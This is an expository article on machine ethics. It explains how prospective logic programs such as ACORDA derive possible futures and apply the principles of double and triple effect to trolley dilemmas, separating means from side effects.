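# How machine moral agents reason about the futures they intend

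## What it means for a machine to judge an act by the future it intends

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose behaviour meets moral standards. In one approach, called prospective reasoning, an artificial agent derives the possible futures of each action open to it before acting, and chooses among them on moral grounds. Researchers have built such agents since 2006, at first as logic programs and later with robot simulators, planning systems and language models. Besides comparing outcomes, many of these agents work out which parts of a future they would be acting to bring about and which would only be side effects.

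Two thought experiments show why that matters. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave it the two forms that recur throughout machine ethics. In the bystander case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers. A passer-by can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the passer-by stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which will kill him and save the five. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong.

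An agent that counts only deaths cannot tell the two cases apart. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel assign a value of 5 if the five survive and −5 if they die, and 1 if the one survives and −1 if he dies. Throwing the switch leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. Pushing the man and not pushing him give the same two totals, so a rule of choosing the highest total recommends both throwing the switch and pushing the man.

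### States, plans and means

To represent the difference, an agent needs a description of how each ending comes about. Lindner and colleagues take theirs from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions. A state gives the value of every variable in the model at one moment. The four variables in their bystander model are whether the one man is alive, whether the five are alive, where the trolley is, and which way the lever points. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can act, and a set of effects, which may depend on the current state. The model also contains events that happen whatever the agent does. Here the trolley advances at time 1 onto whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it hits whoever is there.

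A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. The goal is what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, which in both cases is the survival of the five. A means is something the plan brings about that the goal depends on. To test whether a fact is a means, Lindner and colleagues delete it from the effects that produce it and run the plan again. The fact is a means if any such deletion makes the goal fail. Goals and means together make up the intended states. A side effect is a consequence that the agent foresees but does not act to bring about.

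This deletion test separates the two trolley cases. If we remove the man's death from the bystander plan, the lever still sends the trolley onto the side track and the five still live, so his death is a side effect. On the footbridge, the push leaves the man dead on the track. If we remove that effect, he remains on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death was a means.

"Permissible" is weaker than "best" or "required". An act is permissible under a moral principle if it doesn't breach that principle. Thomson found that people who agreed that Foot's trolley driver may turn the trolley still disagreed over whether he had to.

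### Four shared operations

Methods developed since 2006 differ greatly in their mechanisms but share four operations. The agent lists the actions it can take, normally including doing nothing, and derives the consequences of each. It then marks the resulting states as goals, means or side effects, and applies a moral principle to the result. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe a cycle of this kind in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. Their program generates hypothetical decisions, reasons forward to their consequences, and then uses a moral rule to prefer some of the resulting scenarios over others.

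In the trolley models, the modeller supplies most of the input, including which actions exist, how the trolley behaves and how good or bad each fact is. The program does the derivation and the marking. This is little work for a story with one lever, but it grows quickly once a plan has many steps and several of them can contribute to the same harm.

### The principle of double effect

These systems most often apply the principle of double effect to the trolley cases. Under this principle, harm may be permissible as a side effect of a sufficiently good end, but not as a goal or a means. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they do not intend the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional Catholic formulations, each with four conditions. Lindner and colleagues use five,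 because they separate the requirement that the agent intend something good from the requirement that it intend nothing bad. Those two conditions concern only the agent's goals, and a further condition covers means.

| Condition | Bystander: throw the switch | Footbridge: push the man |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | Holds: moving a lever has value 0 | Fails: pushing has value −1 |
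| The agent intends something good | Holds: the goal is that the five survive | Holds: same goal |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Holds: no death is part of the goal | Holds: no death is part of the goal |
| No harm is a means to the goal | Holds: the five live even without the man's death | Fails: without it the trolley reaches the five |
| The good outweighs the bad | Holds: 5 − 1 = 4 | Holds: 5 − 1 = 4 |

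Throwing the switch is therefore permissible and pushing the man is not, which matches the usual human verdict. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails for two reasons. The modeller assumed that pushing is bad in itself and wrote this into the program as a number, but the program worked out from the model that the man's death is a means.

Even the derived result depends on how finely the modeller describes the harm. The footbridge model uses one fact, "dead on the track", to represent both that the man's body lies in the trolley's path and that he is dead. The trolley stops because his body is in the way, whether or not he is dead. If the modeller splits the fact in two and the test deletes only the death, the body still blocks the track and the five still live, so the death now counts as a side effect. The push would then fail only because the modeller gave it a value of −1. Philosophers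 call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no clear resolution has emerged. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose and thereby harms him. Pushing a man into the path of a trolley fits that description however the modeller divides up the facts.

The condition on outweighing is also loose, since Lindner and colleagues require only that the values in the final state add up to more than zero. If there were a third track with nobody on it, turning the trolley towards the one man would still meet all five conditions, although the agent could have saved everyone. Many philosophical statements of the principle rule this out. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, for instance, includes the requirement that there be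 no better way to achieve the good. To check that, a machine must search for alternative plans and compare them with the one it is judging.

### The loop case

Thomson devised a further case that is difficult for the whole approach. In the loop case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track, so a trolley sent along it would come back and kill the five from the other direction if the one man on the loop were not heavy enough for his body to stop it. Thomson asks whether the passer-by may throw the switch.

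On one simple account that Thomson considered, an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved them had that person gone out of existence just beforehand. The five would still be saved in the bystander case but not in the loop case, where the agent needs the man there just as much as on the footbridge. If hitting him is a means, the principle of double effect makes throwing the switch impermissible. But the agent throws the same switch in the bystander case, and Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. She concluded that something else must explain the moral contrast between the cases. On her account, the bystander redirects an existing threat by turning a trolley, which in itself infringes nobody's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does. The philosopher Frances Kamm has instead tried to repair double effect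 with a "triple effect" principle that distinguishes acting because a harm will occur from acting in order that it occur.

Opinion on the loop case is split. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite survey research in which people judged throwing the switch impermissible, as double effect implies, but they also cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka's report that most moral philosophers find it permissible. The largest body of data comes from *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), which draws on answers from 70,000 website visitors. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the bystander case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country.

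These figures fit double effect only in part. If people objected solely to using a death as a means, their responses to the loop case should resemble those to the footbridge case, but they are closer to those for the bystander case. Awad and colleagues point out that the footbridge case also differs from the bystander case in requiring the agent to use bodily force on the victim. The loop case requires no such force, which probably explains some of the gap. The sample is also limited because visitors chose to take part, and of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32. Visitors judged what the man at the switch should do, rather than what he is permitted to do.

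People's answers to the loop case also depend on what they have just read. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found this effect in *Putting the Trolley in Order* and argued that it undermines the value of these judgements as evidence. According to Andow's account of the result in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (2019), more people called the act permissible when the loop case followed a simple switch case than when it followed one in which a platform moves the victim into the trolley's path. A machine's agreement with human opinion on the loop case is therefore weak evidence that the machine's principle is sound.

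### Machine moral agents

A machine moral agent is an artificial agent that uses moral considerations in choosing its actions. It need not be conscious or responsible for what it does. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes implicitly from explicitly ethical agents. Designers build moral considerations into an implicitly ethical agent as fixed responses, as with a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit device that warns of approaching ground. An explicitly ethical agent has general principles and works out what they require in each situation. Moor argued that this takes neither consciousness nor free will, since a chess program has neither and still plays chess. He reserved the category of full ethical agent for beings that have such features, mainly normal adult humans. A program that derives futures and applies double effect to them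 is explicitly ethical in Moor's sense. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) sets a stricter standard, by which an agent is explicitly ethical only if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. A small program that returns a predictable verdict on a fully specified trolley case would not qualify. An agent that is explicitly ethical in Moor's broader sense still counts as a machine moral agent.

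### Permission before the act and blame after it

An agent that reasons prospectively has to judge an option using what it knows before acting. Thomson noted that this is risky, because the five people on the track might be gangsters dressed as workmen who have tied the one man to the side track, hoping a passer-by will turn the trolley onto him. An agent that didn't know this could apply its principle correctly and still do something it would have rejected had it known.

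Blame concerns an agent and something it has already done. It can differ from a judgement about what the agent may do now, even when nobody is mistaken about the facts. Thomson imagined a surgeon who has poisoned five patients and now repents. Each patient needs an organ, and the surgeon could save all five by killing one healthy visitor and using the visitor's organs. If the surgeon refrains, the five die and the surgeon will have killed five people, which is worse than killing one. Thomson held that the surgeon must still refrain, so how bad the surgeon's whole record will be afterwards does not settle what the surgeon may do now.

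When a machine causes harm, a further question is who should bear the blame. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of a robotic floor cleaner that pushes a toddler down the stairs. If the cleaner is only implicitly ethical, it did what its program made it do, and any blame belongs to people, such as the developers or the parents. It makes sense to ask whether the machine itself was at fault only if it is explicitly ethical in their strict sense. Some philosophers would also treat intention as a matter of blame, holding that it bears on how well an agent deliberated but not on whether the act was permissible.

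## Logic programs that look ahead at possible futures, 2006 to 2009

An agent needs a list of its options and their predicted consequences before it can classify a death as a means or a side effect. *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA* (Lopes and Pereira, 2006) described a system that produces both. ACORDA, Portuguese for "wake up", came from the Universidade Nova de Lisboa. Its first application was dental diagnosis, and Pereira and Saptawijaya later used it to run the trolley cases.

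### Rules, defaults and assumptions

A logic program is a list of rules, each with a head to the left of an arrow and a body to the right. The rule `drink ← tea` means the agent has a drink if it has tea. If the body contains several conditions, all of them must hold, and if the body is empty, the rule is a fact. If several rules share a head, any one of them is enough to establish it.

Conditions can be negative. The condition `not coffee` holds if the program cannot derive `coffee`. Logic programmers call this default negation, and it treats anything the program cannot derive as false. Conclusions are therefore provisional, because a new fact may let the program derive something that an earlier conclusion assumed was false. This suits an agent that has to act on incomplete information.

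Negative conditions can also depend on each other. Take a program with two rules, `tea ← not coffee` and `coffee ← not tea`. Whether each rule applies depends on the result of the other, so we can't settle either one first. Stable models, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced in 1988, handle this by guessing and checking. We guess which statements are true, treat all others as false, apply the rules, and check whether they derive exactly what we guessed. If we guess tea alone, the first rule derives tea and the second derives nothing, so the guess is stable. Coffee alone is stable for the same reason. If we guess neither, the rules derive both drinks, and if we guess both, the rules derive nothing, so neither guess is stable. The program therefore has two stable models, and the pair of rules works as a free choice between tea and coffee.

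An abducible is a hypothesis that the program cannot derive from its rules but may assume to see what follows. It can be an action, such as throwing a switch, or something outside the agent's control, such as a disease or a storm. ACORDA attaches a pair of rules like the one above to each abducible, so that a scenario either includes it or leaves it out. Ten independent abducibles would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

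An abductive stable model is one coherent scenario, made of the assumed abducibles and everything the program derives from them. Pereira, Dell'Acqua and Lopes, in *On Preferring and Inspecting Abductive Models* (2009), define it by adding conditions to the guess-and-check test. Let P be the program, Δ the set of abducibles assumed, and M the candidate scenario. Then M must satisfy

M = least(P ∪ Δ ∪ Default(P ∪ Δ, M)).

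Here Default(P ∪ Δ, M) contains `not A` for every statement A that has no rule whose body holds in M. "Least" means the smallest set of statements that satisfies the rules, given those defaults. The further conditions cover the filters and preferences described below.

Finally, an integrity constraint discards every scenario in which a stated condition holds. Its head is ⊥, the symbol for falsity. The constraint `⊥ ← thirsty, not drink` discards every scenario in which the agent is thirsty and has nothing to drink.

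### The agent's cycle

Pereira and Lopes, in *Prospective Logic Agents* (2009), describe the full cycle of such an agent. It starts with rules that activate a goal when certain conditions hold; a toothache, for example, activates the goal of finding its cause. For this step ACORDA uses a more cautious method than stable models, one that leaves undefined anything that depends on an open choice. The agent therefore has one definite set of active goals before it assumes anything. If it cannot meet all of them together, it also generates scenarios that meet only some.

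From each goal the program reasons backwards, first to the rules that have the goal as their head, then to the conditions in those rules, and so on until it reaches abducibles. It ignores any abducible that does not lie on one of these paths. The rest must pass a filter:

`consider(A) ← expect(A), not expect_not(A)`

The program considers an abducible only if the present situation gives some reason to expect it and no reason not to. The modeller writes the rules for `expect` and `expect_not`.

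Two programs generate the scenarios. XSB, a Prolog system, reasons backward and settles whatever it can without making a choice. It passes the rest to Smodels, which computes stable models. Smodels reasons forward from each set of assumptions, so every scenario includes its relevant consequences.

A priori preferences, which are part of the program, affect which scenarios the agent generates. The agent then uses a posteriori preferences to compare the finished scenarios by their consequences and choose among them. If a single scenario is left, the agent commits to it by adding the scenario's assumptions to the knowledge base as facts.

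If several scenarios are left, the agent consults outside sources, which Pereira and Lopes call oracles. An oracle may be a sensor, a laboratory test, another agent or a person. The agent exhausts its own knowledge first, because consulting an oracle can be expensive. After consulting one, it searches again, since the answer may rule out one hypothesis and make another available. If several scenarios still remain, the agent simulates each one separately until it can choose between them. Pereira and Lopes deliberately left open how the agent should manage these simulations.

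Lopes and Pereira's dental program illustrates the cycle in an early version that allowed only one abducible per scenario. A patient feels pain when the dentist taps a tooth. Reasoning back from the goal of explaining the pain, ACORDA finds three hypotheses: a lesion around the tip of the root, a horizontal fracture and a vertical fracture. No preference decides between them, so it queries an oracle about the X-ray, which shows no fracture traces but does show a dark area called a radiolucency. Under the program's rules, this combination counts against both fractures, and ACORDA commits to the lesion. This triggers a new goal, finding where the lesion came from, and the cycle starts again.

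Lopes and Pereira distinguish this process from ordinary planning, which works with a fixed set of actions. In ACORDA, a new assumption or an oracle's answer can add or remove options during the search. The filters keep the number of scenarios manageable in small programs, but in the worst case that number still doubles with each additional relevant abducible.

### Checking for a side effect

Most consequences of an action don't affect the decision, so deriving them all wastes time. An agent could instead query only the consequences that matter to it. But in a program with abducibles, a query can change the scenario, because the program will assume whatever would make the answer "yes".

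*Side-Effect Inspection for Decision Making* (Pereira and Pinto, 2009) gives the example of a thirsty person who can drink water or beer and wants to know whether driving afterwards would be safe. Beer makes the person drunk. If the program queries `drunk` in the ordinary way, it can make `drunk` true by assuming that the person drinks beer, even though water would also quench the thirst.

The predicate `inspect` prevents this. The condition `inspect(drunk)` holds only if drunkenness follows from assumptions that the program makes for another reason, here to deal with the thirst. The program reasons back from `drunk` to `drink_beer` as usual. When it reaches that abducible, it records it for a later check instead of assuming it. Once it has a complete solution, it looks for `drink_beer` among the assumptions, and finds it in the beer scenario but not in the water scenario. The example also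 includes a rule that drinking leaves a wet glass, but the program never has to derive this because the decision doesn't depend on the glass.

An integrity constraint against drunkenness would delete the beer scenario, whereas `inspect` keeps both scenarios and supplies a fact for comparing them.

### Tea, coffee and scones

The following program from *Prospective Logic Agents* combines most of these devices. Its three abducibles are tea, coffee and scones.

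| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `drink ← tea` and `drink ← coffee` | Either tea or coffee provides a drink |
| `⊥ ← thirsty, not drink` | A thirsty agent must have a drink |
| `expect(tea)` and `expect(coffee)` | Both drinks are normally options |
| `expect_not(coffee) ← blood_pressure_high` | High blood pressure takes coffee off the list |
| `expect(scones) ← inspect(tea)` | Scones are an option only in scenarios that already include tea |
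| `coffee ⊳ tea ← sleepy` | When sleepy, the agent prefers coffee to tea |

The rule for scones needs `inspect` because wanting a scone should not be a reason for having tea. Without `inspect`, the program could assume tea just to make scones available.

Three abducibles can combine in eight ways. Thirst rules out the two combinations that have no drink, and the scones rule excludes coffee with scones but no tea. That leaves five scenarios. Two contain both tea and coffee, because this version has no rule against it. Pereira and colleagues add such a rule in their version, which has no scones. Combining the two versions gives the following scenarios.

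| Situation | Both drinks allowed | At most one drink |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Tea; coffee; tea and coffee; tea and scones; tea, coffee and scones | Tea; coffee; tea and scones |
| Thirsty and sleepy | Coffee; tea and coffee; tea, coffee and scones | Coffee |
| Thirsty and sleepy, with high blood pressure | Tea; tea and scones | Tea; tea and scones |

These are the scenarios of the whole program. If thirst were the agent's only reason to act, the scenarios containing scones would not appear, because no rule for `drink` mentions scones and backward reasoning would never reach them.

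Sleepiness activates the preference for coffee, written `coffee ⊳ tea`. In this language, that means that wherever coffee is an option, the agent may assume tea only if it also assumes coffee. If the agent can have just one drink, only coffee is left. If it can have both, a sleepy agent may still have tea with its coffee, which is not what people usually mean by preferring coffee. To get the intended result, the modeller has to add a rule that limits the agent to one drink.

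High blood pressure then rules out coffee. The preference has no effect once coffee is unavailable, so tea becomes an option again even though the agent is still sleepy. The program does all of this a priori, without examining what drinking tea or coffee would lead to.

### Choosing by consequences

One option is often preferable to another because of what it leads to. Pereira, Lopes and Dell'Acqua explain in *Pre and Post Preferences over Abductive Models* (2007) why a priori rules handle this badly. Suppose that assuming *a* leads to an unwelcome result *c*, and assuming *b* does not. The modeller could write a rule that prefers *b* to *a* if *c* holds. But whether *c* holds depends on the choice the rule is meant to settle, and this circularity can make the program inconsistent. Every other abducible that leads to *c* would need its own rule. If *c* resulted only from a combination of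 assumptions, the modeller would have to rank whole combinations. It is simpler to generate the scenarios first and then prefer those without *c*.

Their example of a numerical comparison is a trip to the beach on a hot day, by car or by train. The car is comfortable, which is worth 10, but there is a 0.7 probability of a traffic jam, which is worth −8. The train wastes time (−4) but is better for the environment (3). The expected value of each scenario is therefore:

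- Car: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−8) = −2.6
- Train: −4 + 3 = −1

The agent takes the train. It can apply this preference only after generating the scenarios, because the totals depend on facts that differ between scenarios. The modeller supplies all the numbers, and Pereira and Ramli (2009) note that ACORDA itself cannot handle probability theory.

Pereira and Lopes thought that agents with responsible tasks might need precepts that they obey regardless of expected value. Their diagram of the cycle has a place for a "moral theory" at the point where the agent chooses, but they left the content of that theory to other work.

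### Preparing for a tornado

An agent that looks ahead can act to prevent harm as well as to achieve goals. In another program from *Prospective Logic Agents*, a weather forecast gives the agent reason to expect a tornado. One integrity constraint discards any scenario in which the agent considers a tornado but does not deal with the emergency. The agent can deal with it only by boarding up the house, an option available only when it is considering a tornado. A second constraint discards any scenario in which the agent decides to board up the house without having boards at home or going out to buy them.

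In one of the two resulting futures, there is no tornado and the agent doesn't have to do anything. In the other, there is a tornado and the agent boards up the house. If it commits to the second future and has no boards, the second constraint requires it to buy some before the storm arrives. Both actions follow from constraints on which futures are acceptable, even though nobody gave the agent the goal of buying boards or protecting the house.

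The program does not determine which of the two futures the agent should prepare for. "Tornado" and "board up the house" are both abducibles, although the agent controls only whether the house is boarded up. If the agent preferred the scenario that takes the least effort, it would choose the future with no tornado, and the house would be unprotected if one came. Pereira and Lopes assume that the agent treats the tornado scenario as more relevant. A modeller who wants a cautious agent has to encode that caution as a preference.

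### Comparing whole courses of events

ACORDA's a posteriori preferences compare only the immediate consequences of a single decision. In *Evolution Prospection* (2009), Pereira and Han argued that this is too weak for an agent looking several steps ahead, because the option that looks best now may rule out better ones later. They built a system that compares whole sequences of decisions, and described it further in *Evolution Prospection in Decision Making*, an extended version of the paper.

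In this system, each alternative commitment starts a new branch, and every branch can divide again at the next step. An "evolution" is one path through the resulting tree, recorded as a dated sequence of commitments. How a commitment affects later steps depends on its type:

- A hard commitment is irreversible and remains in the knowledge base as a fact.
- An ongoing commitment stays in force until the agent makes the opposite commitment.
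- A temporary commitment directly affects only the move to the next state, although the agent keeps a record of it.

Pereira and Han illustrate the difference between ongoing and hard commitments with a traveller buying an air ticket. If he has money, he buys a flexible ticket, which is an ongoing commitment. When his mother falls ill, he cancels it and stays at home. If he has just bought a car, he can afford only a saver ticket, which is a hard commitment. He then loses the money he paid for it if he stays at home.

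The system still uses a posteriori preferences for single decisions. Pereira and Han apply them to the dilemma in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and threatens to kill both if she refuses. In the program, she can let both die, choose the first child to die, choose the second, or flip a coin. A preference for fewer deaths rules out letting both die. A second preference compares the probability that she will feel guilty, which Pereira and Han set at 1 if she chooses and 0.5 if she flips a coin, so the program recommends the coin. If she has a special reason to save one child, the rules for `expect_not` exclude both choosing that child to die and flipping the coin, and she chooses the other. The recommendation to flip a coin depends entirely on the two guilt figures, for which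 Pereira and Han offer no evidence.

Their main example of looking further ahead is a general who has the resources to save only one of two cities from attack, city *a* with 1,000 inhabitants or city *b* with 2,000. The next day, the general can counter-attack either a big enemy city or a small one. The attack on the big city can succeed only with the help of John, who lives in city *a* and knows a secret about the enemy. The general therefore has three possible courses.

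| First day | Second day | Probability of winning the war |
|---|---|---|
| Save city *a* | Attack the big city | 0.9 |
| Save city *a* | Attack the small city | 0.01 |
| Save city *b* | Attack the small city | 0.01 |

A general who looks one step ahead compares the populations and saves city *b*. The general then loses city *a* and John, and without John cannot attack the big city. A general who looks two steps ahead compares the probabilities of winning, saves city *a* and attacks the big city.

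Pereira and Han present the second general as the more rational, but that general's program gives no weight to the lives in the larger city. When an agent looks several steps ahead, the system suspends one-step preferences because they might cut off a branch that would turn out well. This removes the preference for saving more people and leaves only a preference about winning. The program would save city *a* even if city *b* had a million inhabitants. To avoid this, the modeller would have to add a preference about lives that applies to whole courses of action.

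Even then, the program could miss some harms. One type of preference compares two courses of action only by what the program can derive at the last step. Saving a city is an ongoing commitment, so the program can still derive its effects at that step, but it could not derive a harm that followed only from a temporary commitment on the first day. A second type of preference uses the history of commitments, but only to count actions or check their order, not to examine what they caused.

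Pereira and Han illustrate these history preferences with the example of a man who has five days to finish a project that needs two days' work. He watches football on the second and third days. On each of the other three days he can work, go to the beach or see a film, which makes 27 possible schedules. Requiring exactly two working days leaves six. The system then prompts him for his preferences. He wants as many trips to the beach as possible, which leaves three schedules, and he wants to go to the beach straight after the football, which leaves one.

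The agent can also make progress by first doing whatever all its options have in common. In another of their examples, a man needs to collect a book from the library and withdraw money from one of three banks, all equally far from his home. He cannot choose between the banks, but every solution includes the library, so he goes there first. One bank is closer to the library than the others, so he can then choose that one.

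Suspending one-step preferences can make the tree of possible courses of action very large, as Pereira and Han acknowledge. Three options at each of ten steps would produce 59,049 courses. They suggest exploring the most promising branches first and keeping a few especially important one-step preferences in force. Their papers contain only small worked examples and no running times, so they do not establish how far ahead such an agent could look in practice.

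### Was there a complete formal semantics?

A formal semantics for a logic programming system defines which answers are correct, independently of how the software computes them. Without one, nobody can prove the software gives the right answer. In both the 2007 conference version and the 2009 journal version of *Prospective Logic Agents*, Pereira and Lopes wrote that it was "too early" to give a complete semantics for ACORDA, because the system was still changing. They had precisely defined each component but not the combination.

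Formal definitions followed for much of the system. *On Preferring and Inspecting Abductive Models* (January 2009) defines abductive stable models with expectations, preferences and inspection. It also gives a translation into simpler programs and a theorem that the translation yields exactly the scenarios the definition requires. Pereira, Dell'Acqua and colleagues restated these definitions with more examples in *Inspecting and Preferring Abductive Models* (2011). The definitions cover how scenarios are generated at one moment. Pereira and Han's extended paper covers the passage of time. It defines active goals, the types of commitment and the tree of courses, but for a system built on different software from ACORDA's.

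Neither set of definitions covers consulting oracles, so the cycle Pereira and Lopes described still had no complete semantics. Pereira and Han also make the user responsible for writing a posteriori preferences that form a coherent ranking. Their procedure compares courses in pairs and immediately deletes the less preferred one. If both courses have both the better and the worse consequence, a preference rule can apply in both directions, and the course that survives depends on which comparison the procedure makes first.

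In this system, a statement is a "side effect" of a scenario if the program can derive it from the scenario's assumptions without adding any more. This is broader than the sense that matters for double effect, because it includes the agent's goal. Having a drink counts as a side effect of having tea, even if the agent had the tea in order to have a drink. The system can therefore derive what each option would bring about, but it does not mark which of those results the agent intends. Anyone applying double effect has to write that distinction into the program.

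## The trolley cases as prospective logic programs, 2007 to 2011

In 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote ACORDA programs that apply the principle of double effect to six trolley cases. Because ACORDA does not mark which results an agent intends, they added rules that label each killing as intentional or not. A longer version, which became the book chapter *Modeling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2011), added Kamm's principle of triple effect.

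### Six ways to save five people

The six cases come from research on human moral judgement by the legal scholar John Mikhail. In each, an agent can watch a trolley kill five people, or can save them at the cost of one man's life. Three of the six are the bystander, footbridge and loop cases. The others vary what stops the trolley:

- In the man-in-front case, a switch sends the trolley onto a side track, where a heavy object will slow it down and give the five time to escape. A man is standing in front of the object, and the trolley will kill him.
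- In the drop man case, a switch drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and his body stops it.
- In the collapse bridge case, a switch brings down the footbridge itself. The bridge stops the trolley, and a man who was standing on it dies.

According to Pereira and Saptawijaya, Mikhail found that people from varied backgrounds largely agreed that the act was permissible in the bystander, man-in-front and collapse bridge cases, and impermissible in the footbridge, loop and drop man cases. Double effect implies the same judgments, because the man's body stops or slows the trolley in every case that people judged impermissible and in none of the others.

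In the drop man case, the agent throws a switch and never touches the victim, so bodily force cannot explain why people object to dropping the man, though it may explain part of the objection to the footbridge case. The people in these studies could not say which rule they were following. Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser proposed that people apply moral principles unconsciously, much as they apply the grammar of their own language.

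### The bystander program

Each case has its own program. The one for the bystander case starts with three facts: there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human. The rest of the program specifies what the agent can do and what follows. A capital letter stands for any object or number, so `human(X)` holds for anything the program lists as human.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `expect(watching)` | Watching is always an option |
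| `train_straight ← consider(watching)` | If the agent watches, the trolley goes straight on |
| `end(die(5)) ← train_straight` | Five people then die |
| `expect(throwing_switch) ← side_track` | Throwing the switch is an option if there is a side track |
| `turn_side ← consider(throwing_switch)` | If the agent throws the switch, the trolley turns |
| `kill(1) ← human(X), on_side(X), turn_side` | The trolley then kills one person if a human is on the side track |
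| `end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← turn_side, kill(N)` | The five are saved, and the agent kills N people without intending to |

Another declaration makes the two options exclusive, so the agent cannot both watch and throw the switch. If the program assumes `throwing_switch`, it derives that the trolley turns, that John dies, and that the scenario ends in `end(save_men, ni_kill(1))`. Here `ni` stands for "not intentional". The modeller decided that any death caused by turning the trolley in this case is unintentional and wrote that into the last rule. The program does not test whether it is true.

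The ending for watching has a different form, which cannot carry a label. Pereira and Saptawijaya explain that watching is an omission with only a bad consequence, whereas throwing the switch has both a goal and a bad consequence. As a result, the program cannot represent someone who stands by because he wants the five to die.

### What changes on the footbridge

In the footbridge program, John is heavy and is standing near the agent, Ian. The new action is `shove(X)`, which is available for anything near Ian. Whatever he shoves lands on the track, and if it is heavy it stops the trolley. If it is human, it dies. Two rules then label the ending:

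- `end(save_men, i_kill(N)) ← human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`
- `end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`

The killing counts as intentional if a human stops the trolley, and as unintentional if an object does. The programs for the man-in-front, drop man and collapse bridge cases and for two versions of the loop case use this same pair of rules, although some refer to slowing the trolley. In the drop man program, John is heavy and falls onto the track, so he stops the trolley and the killing is intentional. In the collapse bridge program, the bridge is the heavy object that falls, so it stops the trolley and John's death is unintentional.

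Pereira and Saptawijaya also added a rock to the footbridge and loop cases to see whether the programs would choose a harmless way of saving the five. In one footbridge variant, the man and the rock are both within Ian's reach. In another, only one is there, and the program generates scenarios for each possibility.

### Ruling out killings, then counting deaths

The programs judge the options in two stages. First, integrity constraints remove unacceptable scenarios. One constraint, `⊥ ← not observed_end`, discards any scenario that has no ending, so the program has to follow every option through to its result. Another, `⊥ ← intentional_killing`, discards any scenario with an intentional killing, which a separate rule defines:

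`intentional_killing ← end(save_men, i_kill(Y))`

This constraint takes no account of how many people the killing would save.

In the second stage, a preference compares the remaining scenarios. Suppose N people die if the agent watches and K die if the agent acts. The program discards watching if N is greater than K, and otherwise discards acting. In *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, Pereira and Saptawijaya reduced this preference to two short rules and let the number of people on the side track vary. With four people there, the agent throws the switch. With five, the numbers are equal and the agent watches.

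In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira later compared the two stages to the dual-process model in psychology, in which quick emotional reactions compete with slower deliberation. They likened the constraint to an intuitive reaction against using harm as a means, and the preference to deliberate weighing of welfare. The comparison is loose, because the program must determine how a scenario ends before it can check whether the constraint applies.

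The preference for fewer deaths causes a problem in the variant where Ian has either a man or a rock beside him. Shoving the rock kills nobody, so the preference would discard every scenario in which Ian watches and five people die, even when only the man is there. Like the tornado program, this one doesn't separate what the agent can choose from what it happens to find. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore replaced the preference, for this variant only, with a rule that discards any scenario in which the five die while a rock is within reach.

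### Results

The table shows which options remain after each stage when the programs apply double effect. The last column shows how people judged killing the man in the basic version of each case.

| Case | After the constraints | After the preference | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw switch; watch | Throw switch | Permissible |
| Footbridge, man and rock both there | Shove rock; watch | Shove rock | Impermissible |
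| Footbridge, man or rock there | Watch (man there); watch (rock there); shove rock | Watch (man there); shove rock | Impermissible |
| Two loops, man on the left and rock on the right | Turn right; watch | Turn right | Impermissible |
| One loop, man or rock on it | Watch (man there); watch (rock there); turn towards rock | Watch (man there); turn towards rock | Impermissible |
| Man-in-front | Throw switch; watch | Throw switch | Permissible |
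| Drop man | Watch | Watch | Impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | Throw switch; watch | Throw switch | Permissible |

Mikhail's participants judged whether an act was permissible, so their judgments should be compared with the options that remain after the constraints are applied, before the preference is. The two match in all six cases, since the option that kills the man remains only where people thought it permissible. The preference then selects among the permissible options. In the bystander case it discards watching, which implies that the agent should throw the switch. Mikhail's data do not show whether people think throwing it is required as well as permissible.

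### Acting because a harm will occur

Double effect forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, but many philosophers think turning it is permissible. Kamm's principle of triple effect is meant to allow the turn. Like double effect, the principle forbids acting *in order that* a harm occur, but it permits acting *because* a harm will occur, if the agent does not aim at the harm. For example, a person might walk home at night because the streets will be lit, without walking home in order to have them lit.

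On Kamm's account, the agent in the loop case turns the trolley to get it away from the five. This creates a new problem, since the trolley would come round the loop and hit them from the other side if the man on the loop weren't there to block it. The agent turns the trolley because it will hit him, but not in order to hit him. If the loop were empty and the agent pushed a man onto it, the agent would be acting in order to make the trolley hit him.

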